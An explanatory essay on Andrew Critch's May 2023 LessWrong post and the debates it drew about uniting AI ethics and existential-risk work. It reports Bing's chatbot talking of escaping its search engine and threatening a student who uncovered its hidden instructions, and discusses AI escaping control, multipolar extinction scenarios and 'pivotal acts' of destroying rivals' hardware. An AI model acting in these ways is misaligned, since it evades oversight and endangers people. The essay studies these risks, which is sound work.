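# Andrew Critch's May 2023 call to unite present-harm and existential-risk concerns about AI

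## What did Critch argue, and what prompted it?

On 24 May 2023 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), posted a list of his opinions on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers had debated those dangers for well over a decade. He titled it *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*.

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, and "x-safety" is Critch's word for preventing it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Critch wrote that he had spent about five years pushing the two terms as replacements for "long-term" AI risk and safety. "Long-term" suggests that the problem is distant, but Critch thinks it is close.

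Critch wanted people who work on bias, unfairness and unemployment to be treated as allies in preventing extinction, whereas many of his colleagues saw them as competitors for attention. He thought people were attacking OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, more than was good for anyone's safety. He also wanted everyone in these arguments to be kinder. He included many other opinions, some of them drastic, and apologised in advance to readers who couldn't remember which side he was on.

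Critch earned his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine-learning models. He says he began worrying about existential risk in 2010, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng came to Berkeley and convinced him that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) would arrive within their lifetimes. Critch notes that Ng later began comparing such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

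Critch has since worked for or founded several of the field's institutions. According to his LessWrong biography, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality while still a doctoral student, worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital, and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups studying how to keep a superhuman AI under human control. He was the first full-time employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the company Encultured AI.

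Research that Critch discussed in a podcast interview is more useful for understanding the 2023 post than his job titles are. Filan (2020) asked him about "negotiable reinforcement learning", the problem of two parties with different beliefs and preferences who build one AI agent together. The paper they discussed proves that the agent must favour the preferences of whichever party held the more accurate beliefs, or else both parties would prefer some other agent. The post doesn't use this theorem, but it deals throughout with the question behind it, how several parties can share control of a machine.

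### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Between the two releases, in February, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, put the company's technology into its Bing search engine, and the chatbot drew bad press within days. Fortune (2023) described a conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose in which the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, professed love for Roose and produced text about wanting to escape its search engine. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports other cases, including a vow of revenge on a German student who had uncovered some of the bot's hidden instructions. Microsoft blamed very long conversations. Critch wrote in May that Microsoft's recent behaviour had raised his estimate of the danger from a single out-of-control AI.

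On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Critch signed early, and the institute listed him among the prominent signatories. The letter drew headlines and debate, but according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it had no effect on the industry's pace.

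OpenAI, meanwhile, was asking for regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing on 16 May that government intervention would be critical (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed that developers should need licences and have to pass tests before releasing a model (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

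Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by capping how fast capability may grow each year. They also wanted an international inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The inspectorate would concentrate on existential risk, and weaker systems would be exempt from such rules so as not to "water down the focus". This is close to the separation of concerns that Critch complained of two days later, though he did not link the two. He said only that he could not yet tell whether he agreed with OpenAI's approach, and that he appreciated the chance to discuss it.

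Protesters confronted Altman that month, and Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) mentions similar pickets outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in the week of Critch's post.

### Two communities and one letter

People who worried about AI that spring were divided. The AI ethics community works mainly on who holds power over the technology and on present harms, which are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, unfair treatment, and lost jobs. The AI safety community, many of whose members read LessWrong, works mainly on existential risk.

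The pause letter set people concerned with present harms against those concerned with existential risk, even though its drafters drew on both groups' ideas. They warned of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace us, all in the same paragraph. Their first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard text of AI safety, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

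Those four rejected the letter, though they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-made media. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the sensible parts. According to the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms a privilege that some people don't have.

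Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cites, also objected to it, but from a position closer to Critch's. She has argued in her own work that present-day AI can already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change, without first reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the critics that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter was thus already a limited attempt to unite the two kinds of worry, since it listed both, but it did not win over these critics.

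The quarrel was still going the day before Critch posted. A commentator in Fortune (2023) described how AI researchers and ethicists had "piled on" Senator Chris Murphy for a warning about AI, accusing him of hype and of focusing on the wrong issues. Murphy replied that such attacks stopped people like him from joining the conversation. The commentator thought both sides had a point and found the dispute sad.

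Others had tried to reconcile the two communities before Critch. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists earlier attempts by Prunkl and Whittlestone, Baum, Stix and Maas, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, most of whom asked for fairly narrow cooperation between them. Critch had also made part of the case in a 2020 post on research areas.

### The post under its six headings

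Critch grouped his views by subject, and the order is his.

| Heading | Critch's position |
|---|---|
| Pausing | In favour, by means of collective bargaining agreements between individuals, companies and states. |
| OpenAI | A good influence on balance. Its openness makes it an easy target, and the attacks have gone too far. |
| Microsoft | Reckless. Regulators should probably ban it from training large models, and more responsible investors should buy OpenAI back from it. |
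| Facebook/Meta | Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, used to argue thoughtfully about AI. Rude safety advocates share the blame for the decline since. |
| AI x-risk in general | Humanity will probably not survive the next fifty years. Bias, unfairness and unemployment belong to the same problem. Drastic action by one powerful party usually makes things worse. |
| How to approach AI risk | For democracy, tolerant of protests even when he dislikes their timing, and "somewhat-desperately positive on empathy". |

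Critch had reason to expect readers to misjudge where he stood. He signed the pause letter, which was a response to OpenAI's GPT-4, and then called himself "on-net, a fan of OpenAI". Yet he wanted Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI, out of AGI development altogether. He gave humanity about a 20 percent chance of lasting another fifty years, but he opposed the most desperate remedy that people with similar estimates were discussing.

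The list is more coherent than his apology suggests. It includes a pause that the parties negotiate, a ban that a federal agency imposes, and a buyout that leaves Microsoft with some of its money. These are all large changes, but each goes through a public institution or requires somebody's consent. Critch seems to care less about how drastic a measure is than about who carries it out. He had developed this view the year before in two posts about "pivotal acts".

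### The objection to pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines it broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Critch uses it more narrowly, for one big act by one person, institution or AI system that is enough to turn humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. The usual proposal is that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force. Critch's examples of force include wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and making threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.

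In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch criticizes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. They reasoned that AGI could kill everyone unless its makers aligned it with great care, and that even if the first group managed this, one of the other projects would eventually build an unsafe AGI if allowed to continue. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

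Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say *the world*, rather than *the group*, allows the other projects to continue. The conclusion depends on this change, because if stopping dangerous projects is the world's job, the first group has an alternative to attacking. A company will probably develop other startling capabilities on its way to AGI. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

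He also argues that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A lab that means to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people make poor partners for other institutions, and as the team grows they begin to suspect one another. If they ever get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can defend itself. Rivals also learn of the plan as staff change jobs. Those rivals then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and they take more risks to get to AGI first.

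Critch does think humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. He objects only to AGI developers planning to do it themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he sketches an "AI immune system", a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He thinks the second route is safer and easier.

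Yudkowsky replied scathingly in the comments, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about this example, because Critch had asked readers to assume the immune system would work, and spreading the task over many institutions does not remove the coercion.

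Another commenter on the earlier post objected that people who favour pivotal acts are not committing a fallacy but are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions to act, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This objection is harder to answer, because by May 2023 Critch himself rated the chance of an adequate regulatory effort as small. He can still reply that he claimed only that a distributed process was safer and more practical to attempt than one lab acting alone, not that it would succeed. His point about intentions also doesn't depend on regulators succeeding, because a lab that frightens its rivals speeds up the race either way.

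Critch makes the same point more generally in the 2023 post. He expects that existential risk usually increases when a powerful person or institution practices "highly strategic consequentialism", choosing whatever act seems likely to produce the best result. He wants them to try instead to work well as part of society at large.

### What he asked readers to keep, and how they took it

Critch suspected he had given readers too much to remember, so he ended by picking one idea for them to remember: "Please try to be nice to people you disagree with". He meant this to apply even to disagreements about how to approach x-risk, and added that x-risk is real and people need to talk about it.

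*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* has 268 points from reader votes and 39 comments in the LessWrong archive on the mirror site GreaterWrong. It came seventh by points among the posts of May 2023. The longest exchanges were about whether OpenAI's releases had helped or harmed. Other commenters raised Microsoft and Bing, the treatment of LeCun, Critch's attitude to protesters, and how to work with bias researchers who are hostile to the very idea of x-risk. One asked whether Critch had any story in which humanity survives. A side thread discussed whether Yudkowsky was a liability as a public spokesman.

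## Why should bias, unfairness and job loss matter to preventing extinction?

Critch argues this briefly in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* and leaves some steps implicit. He thinks humanity is unlikely to survive AI without a major international effort to regulate it. Countries and factions can make that effort only if they can still cooperate, which depends on what he calls the "fabric of society". Bias, unfairness and unemployment wear that fabric away, so someone who cares only about preventing extinction still has a reason to care about all three.

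Critch gives no example, but suppose companies in a large country replace most of their office staff with software, and the people who lost their jobs elect a government that distrusts every international agreement. A treaty on AI would then be harder to get, even though no AI had tried to hurt anyone.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued for a similar link, treating the social and political damage from existing AI as a "risk factor" that makes other existential dangers worse. The paper proposes ways this could happen but leaves their relative likelihood to later research. Critch doesn't quantify this link either, and it is the least rigorous part of his argument. Crime, housing shortages and many other problems also damage a society, so the same reasoning would make allies of everyone who works on them. His argument gives safety researchers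 a good reason to stop calling bias research a distraction, but it doesn't show whether one more person working on bias would lower the risk as much as one more working on alignment.

### Extinction with no rogue AI

How much the state of society matters to preventing extinction depends partly on how one expects extinction to happen. If the main danger is a singleton, one AI system that escapes human control and dominates everything else, then prevention depends heavily on the engineers who build it. Critch takes that danger seriously but thinks a multipolar failure is more likely, in which many AI systems and companies together cause extinction even though each obeys its owner and no single AI takes over.

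His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this with a story about a "production web". Software companies start selling a management assistant, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so almost all firms automate. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with one another, faster than human-run banks and regulators can follow. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies' goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are harmed.

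In one version, countries that loosen their rules get richer, and stricter countries do the same or lose importance. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of falling behind, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if somebody drops out and doesn't depend on who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and people can swap places at the front without changing the destination. In the production web, competition keeps the process going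 in the same way. Critch thinks that making each AI system care about human survival would help, but that society probably also has to weaken the competitive pressure.

Job loss has a larger role than bias in Critch's argument because it strains society and is also an early stage of the process that could end in extinction. He cites his own earlier report on automation-driven unemployment, which he sums up as "a slippery slope toward automation-driven extinction".

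One commenter doubted that the AIs in Critch's story would let shareholders run out of food and air if they served those shareholders. The commenter argued that an automated chief executive could at least explain to the board what was happening. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to act without checking in, because rival boards had done the same, and that all the boards would be wishing everyone would slow down. He called this a bargaining failure and agreed that the systems in his story were imperfectly aligned.

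The commenter also thought that an advanced economy could preserve human values at very little cost. Critch accepted this for the long run, but he expected companies that aim only to acquire resources to win the early competition. So they disagree mainly about whether people with fairly obedient AI could negotiate protection for themselves in time, and the fabric of society matters to whether they could.

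### What his estimates imply

Critch's 20 percent chance of survival falls below 10 percent without a major international regulatory effort. He called an adequate effort unlikely without giving a number, but his other figures put a floor under its chance, if a "major" effort and an "adequate" one are the same thing. Let r be the chance of the effort, and suppose generously that it would guarantee survival. Then

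r + (1 − r) × 0.10 = 0.20

which makes r about 11 percent. Less generous assumptions push it up. If regulation gave humanity only an even chance, r would have to be 25 percent. In both cases more than half of the 20 percent comes from futures in which regulation succeeds. Anything that makes international cooperation harder thus cuts into most of the hope Critch has left.

Critch put the chance of extinction by a singleton at 15 to 25 percent, up from 10 to 15 percent before he saw how Microsoft was behaving, and the chance of multipolar failure at about 50 percent. These add up to somewhat less than the 80 percent chance of extinction that his survival estimate implies, and he did not account for the rest.

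In October 2024 he published new figures in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*.

| | May 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Within ten years | 80% likely before the end of 2029 |
| Extinction after one AI system escapes control | 15–25% | 35% |
| Gradual, multipolar extinction | About 50% | 50% |
| Extinction overall | About 80% within fifty years | About 85% by 2050 |

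The bottom row understates how much more pessimistic he had become, because fifty years from 2023 runs to 2073. Critch told a reader that the 35 and 50 percent don't overlap, because he counts a death by gradual automation in the 50 percent only if humans never lost control of an early AGI. He expects most of the loss-of-control danger to fall before 2030. He thinks gradual automation would most likely become irreversible between 2030 and 2040 and kill the last people in the decade after.

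By then he was calling the slower process "industrial dehumanization". Mining, construction, manufacturing and freight can keep machines going without any people. Health care, farming and education exist for humans, and he fears they will wither. Critch and Stuart Russell had written about this kind of extinction more generally in their paper *TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*.

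Critch's 2024 post also adds a motive that the production web lacked. Some people, whom he calls successionists, accept that machines will replace humanity, and obedient AI would help them bring this about. He guesses, from talking to hundreds of colleagues rather than from a survey, that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers feel this way. If he is even roughly right, aligning AI with individual owners can't be enough. He proposes building up industries that serve people, so that those industries have money and lobbyists to use on humanity's side, and he co-founded a healthcare company for this purpose. Fairer algorithms play little part in this plan, but concern about machines displacing workers is now central to it.

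These figures are all personal judgements, not derived from data or a formal model. Even if they are inaccurate, the case for unification requires only a substantial chance of multipolar failure and some chance that cooperation could prevent it.

### Research that makes regulation look possible

Critch had earlier given a more technical reason to value work on fairness. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he rated ten fields by how much further research in them would help prevent extinction. He judged each field by whether it would help society meet "governance demands", which are social or political pressures for AI to have some property, such as being fair or not causing human extinction.

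Companies can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. That argument is harder to sustain when a solution is one year of research away than when it is ten, so computer scientists who start on the problem early make it easier for lawmakers to act. Critch thought that fairness research also helped regulation in general, because each demand that technologists satisfy makes it more plausible that governments can place demands on AI. People would then be less skeptical of a demand for AI that doesn't kill everyone.

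Critch gave fairness research 6 out of 10 for helpfulness, and gave accountability and interpretability (making a system's reasoning legible to humans) 8 each. Besides its effect on regulation, he hoped fairness research would make researchers practise encoding a value that serves a whole society and look at the people their systems affect. It might also turn them against concentrated power, since it is unfair to gamble with everybody's life without asking them. However, he did not think the field was short of researchers, and scored its neglect as falling from 7 out of 10 in 2015 to 3 in 2020. He was asking safety researchers to respect the field and learn from it more than to move into it in large numbers.

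Critch gave preference learning, which trains AI systems on what people want, 1 out of 10. He reasoned that companies would pay for it anyway, because it helps them make products and advertisements that people click on. He also argued that faster progress would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He thought the same of alignment research generally, and said so on a forum devoted to alignment. The highest-scoring reply came from Paul Christiano, whose work as first author included a paper Critch had listed as a good example of preference learning.

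Christiano thought Critch had left out the obvious benefit of alignment, which is that developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to release powerful systems that do things nobody wants. He also questioned whether safety research merely brings release dates forward. He suggested that a company may release a product when its reliability and speed together are good enough, in which case better safety techniques would make the released product safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much to these decisions that he treats it as the only factor.

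Christiano expected firms, governments and markets to continue much as before, with aligned AI representing the people in them. Critch answered that giving everybody a more powerful assistant might only speed up a destructive society. He wanted AI systems that fit into society, by which he meant that outsiders could see the systems were fair and beneficial.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that Critch's near-zero score for preference learning was too low even by Critch's own criteria. A demand such as "AI should be fair" is vague. To meet it, someone has to work out which behaviour counts as fair and turn that into a training signal, and many of the papers Critch listed under preference learning address this problem. Preference learning therefore supplies much of what he needs for the fields he rated highly.

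Shah has the stronger argument here. Critch was right that preference learning would speed up products, since OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT. But developers also use it to make chatbots less biased, and reducing bias is clearly a governance demand.

Two other commenters questioned the step from research to law. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already make such companies document every stage of development and can keep a product off the market. He argued that governments could treat AI developers the same way without waiting for any technical advance. Daniel Filan, who had interviewed Critch that year, objected that many governance demands are bad, for instance when an industry captures its regulator and shuts out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands, and said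 he valued fairness because "When things are more fair, people fight less".

Critch later widened the point in a post called "Safety isn't safety without a social model". He summarised his argument in a comment, saying that nobody can properly check whether purely technical research, including alignment research, will help or hinder human flourishing unless they have a model of how people, businesses and governments will use it.

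### The trouble with "short term" and "long term"

Critch also criticizes the way safety researchers often called bias and unemployment "short-term" concerns and extinction a "long-term" one, a contrast he had always felt "kinda gross" about using. It makes extinction sound distant and leads people to confuse x-risk with longtermism, a philosophical view about how much the far future matters. But anyone who hopes to be alive in 2040 has a reason to worry about extinction. Critch also thought colleagues who dismissed others as "near-termist" were making x-risk worse by starting fights over airtime.

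In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) criticize the same labels out of concern for present harms. They consider "short term" inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and they note that it can suggest that the people who work on these problems are short-sighted. They also object to calling the prevention of extinction "safety", because this implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Critch had partly anticipated this objection in 2020, when he asked readers to write "existential safety" when they meant extinction and to leave "safety" its ordinary meaning.

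### Would both communities want this?

One commenter on the 2023 post asked Critch how he works with people in bias and fairness who are hostile to the idea of existential risk. The commenter granted that training on human feedback can reduce bias and teach a model something about human values, but thought the two agendas seem to diverge quickly after that. The commenter added that the public might be satisfied once chatbots sounded bland enough, and then stop paying attention to safety. Critch replied to other people under the post, but his comment history shows no reply to this question.

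Critch's argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about bias. It doesn't answer a researcher who already cares about bias and thinks AI will not get out of control. She learns only that people who fear extinction find her work useful for preventing a danger she considers imaginary. Bristow and colleagues write that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root differences between the communities, and they trace the disputes about urgency and resources partly to it.

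Bristow and colleagues also list the ethics side's complaints about the safety side. One is that talk of extinction draws money, students and regulators' attention away from people whom AI is already harming, and that safety advocates have been better at getting sympathisers into influential positions. Another is that companies benefit from this talk. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and it lets executives call for regulation of some future machine while they avoid rules on privacy, copyright or pay. OpenAI's May 2023 proposal to exempt weaker systems from its superintelligence rules shows why critics suspected this. Bristow and colleagues report that some on the ethics side would want safety researchers to admit the benefit to companies before any reconciliation, which Critch's post does not do.

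In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why nobody should care about both. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that people can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants who encountered narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out the other in a person's mind. The experiments didn't examine foundations or legislatures, where the two concerns may compete for a limited number of grants or hearings.

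*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that fear of extinction drives the hype. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have attracted the investment and then, as development sped up, caused the fear. The paper also notes that companies publicly show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if they wanted people to forget those harms. These points weaken the suspicion that talk of extinction is a deliberate diversion more than they weaken the complaint that regulators and funders have limited attention.

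Others have proposed uniting the two communities on different terms. Stix and Maas suggested limited agreement on policy, in which both sides back the same measure without agreeing on why. This requires much less than Critch's proposal, because nobody has to believe that bias contributes to extinction. The essay *We are fighting a shared battle* proposes uniting against concentrated power, arguing that present harms and existential risk both arise because a few companies are building AI without the public's consent. Ethics researchers could accept this more readily than Critch's version, since their field already studies concentrated power. But it makes the leading AI companies opponents, and Critch also asked people to go easier on OpenAI in the post in which he called for unity.

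Bristow and colleagues recommend that people act as "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with the other side. Critch's post is a fair example, whatever the weaknesses of its argument, because he is a founder of several existential-risk organisations and told LessWrong readers that he cared a lot more about unfairness than most of them did.

AI safety and AI ethics research have been slow to merge. Roytburg and Miller, who studied co-authorship between the two fields, were still looking for ways to unite them in December 2025 (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*). Cooperation has been easier in campaigning. In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues pointed to open letters calling for the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act, for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and for legal protection for independent researchers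 who test AI models. A person could sign any of these without having an opinion about extinction, which is how Stix and Maas had hoped cooperation would work.

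## Did attacks on OpenAI do more harm than good?

Critch claimed that OpenAI had already lowered x-risk, mainly by releasing products that were helpful but often wrong, which gave the public something concrete to argue about. He thought critics were "shooting the messenger", because OpenAI had made more of its products and opinions public than other labs had and so gave them more to attack. He argued that if other companies see the most forthright lab get the worst treatment, they will say less, and the public will understand x-risk less well and be slower to organise against it.

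A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who wishes OpenAI had never existed might still think it foolish to punish it for being candid, and someone who admires the company might think harsh criticism keeps it honest.

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch also says that OpenAI had behaved as he expected from its announcements. He liked its charter, a public statement of principles, because it put the company under pressure from its staff and the public. He thought its testimony to Congress had helped people face x-risk better than they would have if OpenAI didn't exist. One commenter called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to discussion of AI x-risk since Yudkowsky's early essays. Critch replied that he had worried he was the only person posting on LessWrong who thought so.

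### Why Microsoft got no such credit

Critch wanted to ban Microsoft from training large AI models and from deploying models at scale. He didn't mind where regulators set the threshold of computing power, as long as it kept Microsoft from competing to build AGI. He thought Microsoft's early support for OpenAI had been good and deserved some payment. But he wanted investors to "buy back" OpenAI only if the ban was in place, since Microsoft might otherwise spend the proceeds on more AI research. He admitted he had no reason to think any of this would happen.

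One commenter agreed that people might be vilifying OpenAI too much, but found it odd that the same post was so critical of Microsoft. The commenter argued that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and that the result was fairly predictable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, objected more strongly. He considered the Microsoft deal by far the biggest decision OpenAI had made under Altman and held the company responsible for the reckless releases that followed. He also thought Microsoft would probably refuse to give up OpenAI at almost any price.

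Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, asked whether Critch's logic meant Microsoft deserved even more praise than OpenAI, since Bing's chatbot misbehaved more obviously. Another commenter replied that Bing looked rushed, while ChatGPT looked like the work of a company trying hard to be safe and still failing, which the commenter found more worrying. The commenter hadn't checked this impression with any laypeople. Mowshowitz sided with Dai and thought the public had benefited from the Bing episode.

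Critch could answer that he judges Microsoft by what it might do with more dangerous models. That standard is sensible, but OpenAI does worse by it than he allowed, because it chose Microsoft as a partner and the educational value of its mistakes no longer counts in its favor.

Neither the ban nor the buyout happened. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and it still held about that share in March 2026. Buying Microsoft out at that valuation would cost more than ten times the $13 billion it had committed. Microsoft also earned $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

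### Would someone else have raised the alarm?

Much of the argument under Critch's post was about counterfactual impact, the difference an actor made compared with what would have happened without it. An act can have good effects that would have happened anyway. One commenter passed on an example from a private discussion. Suppose OpenAI had never released GPT-4, and the other labs had felt less pressure to race. Some later product would still have frightened the public. If that had happened at the same stage of technical progress, the public would have had the same warning with less racing between labs.

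The commenter thought this was the right way to frame the question but was unsure of the answer. Google and others were probably only about six months from their own releases. If products had come out more gradually, people might also have gotten used to AI without ever becoming alarmed.

A second commenter thought the answer depended on what determines when AGI arrives, and described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing power gets cheap enough. OpenAI can't change that date, so its early models only help, by giving researchers something to study and warning the public. In the other, AGI arrives only after a series of new ideas. In that case, OpenAI brought it closer by committing to large language models and showing everyone else that the approach worked.

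This commenter thought the real world was more like the second, and guessed that without OpenAI something like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later. The commenter still gave OpenAI credit for its charter, its unusual nonprofit structure and its decision to withhold GPT-4's technical details, and ranked it at perhaps the 90th percentile of companies that might have been in its place, but didn't think this made up for the lost years. OpenAI got no credit for releasing ChatGPT, because the commenter thought almost any company would have sold such a product. The commenter saw Critch's praise as shooting the messenger in reverse, since Critch was thanking OpenAI for news of a problem it had caused or worsened.

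The commenter called the figure of 3 to 7 years "just my eyeballing". Google released rival chatbots in 2023 in response to ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't show how long it would otherwise have waited.

### Preparation time

Other commenters doubted that those years would have helped much. Alignment researchers had often assumed that an AGI would work more like a conventional computer program than like a human mind, and language models made this seem less likely. If most of the earlier research was not going to produce useful results, more years of it would have achieved little. In that case, the important thing would be preparation time, the years between when useful alignment research becomes possible and when AGI arrives.

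Suppose, as an invented example, that useful research needs language models, and that without OpenAI they would have arrived in 2027 and AGI in 2037.

| Case | Language models | AGI | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| OpenAI brings both forward by 5 years | 2022 | 2032 | 10 years |
| OpenAI brings only language models forward | 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
| OpenAI brings language models forward by 5 years and AGI by 8 | 2022 | 2029 | 7 years |

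If language models come x years earlier and AGI comes y years earlier, preparation time changes by x − y. The commenter who proposed the term guessed that the second row was closest to the truth. On this view, language models are impressive and practical enough to drive AGI development themselves, and AGI follows after a fairly predictable interval.

The second row shows no loss only if research before language models was worthless. Suppose instead that each year of it was worth a fraction w of a later year. OpenAI then also cost the field wx years of work, and the net change is

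x − y − wx

If both dates move by five years and w is 0.2, the field loses the equivalent of one year. There is good reason to think w is above zero, because Christiano and his colleagues published the kind of preference learning behind ChatGPT in 2017, before large language models existed.

Another commenter said that safety researchers were already doing good work on OpenAI's earlier language models before ChatGPT came out. If so, ChatGPT attracted a rush of investment that brought AGI closer, but it didn't let useful research start any sooner. This is a strong objection to the claim that ChatGPT gave people more time to prepare. It is a weaker objection to Critch's own argument, because the benefit he had in mind was public debate, which the earlier models hadn't produced.

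Mowshowitz compared the actual world with one in which DeepMind works quietly under little pressure to release anything. In that world, Anthropic doesn't exist, investment is much lower, and Microsoft and Meta do far less. He blamed OpenAI for losing Anthropic's founders, who he said left in horror at its failure to take safety seriously. He conceded that there were arguments on both sides, but for him the race that OpenAI set off was decisive. He would be fairly happy that OpenAI had released the current generation of models if everyone could agree to train nothing beyond it.

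He liked Critch's argument about the fabric of society more, and thought it also applied to building houses and making it easier to raise a family, because people need a future they want to protect. But he couldn't see how democracy and empathy would save humanity from an 80 percent chance of extinction.

### What the lab leaders did next

One commenter noted that very few OpenAI employees, and none from Anthropic, signed the pause letter. Critch replied that he expected the heads of the labs to find a way to express more concern before the end of 2023, and invited readers to call him wrong if they didn't. On 30 May, six days after his post, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic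 and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

Critch's prediction came true during the criticism he feared would make companies more guarded. But the commenter had already told him that the pause letter mattered because it was about slowing down, and the new statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

His confidence in the charter turned out to be less justified. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman had apparently tried to remove one director, Helen Toner, who had co-written a policy paper critical of the company. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. Critch had expected pressure from the staff to hold OpenAI to its principles, but the staff used it against the directors whose job was to uphold those principles.

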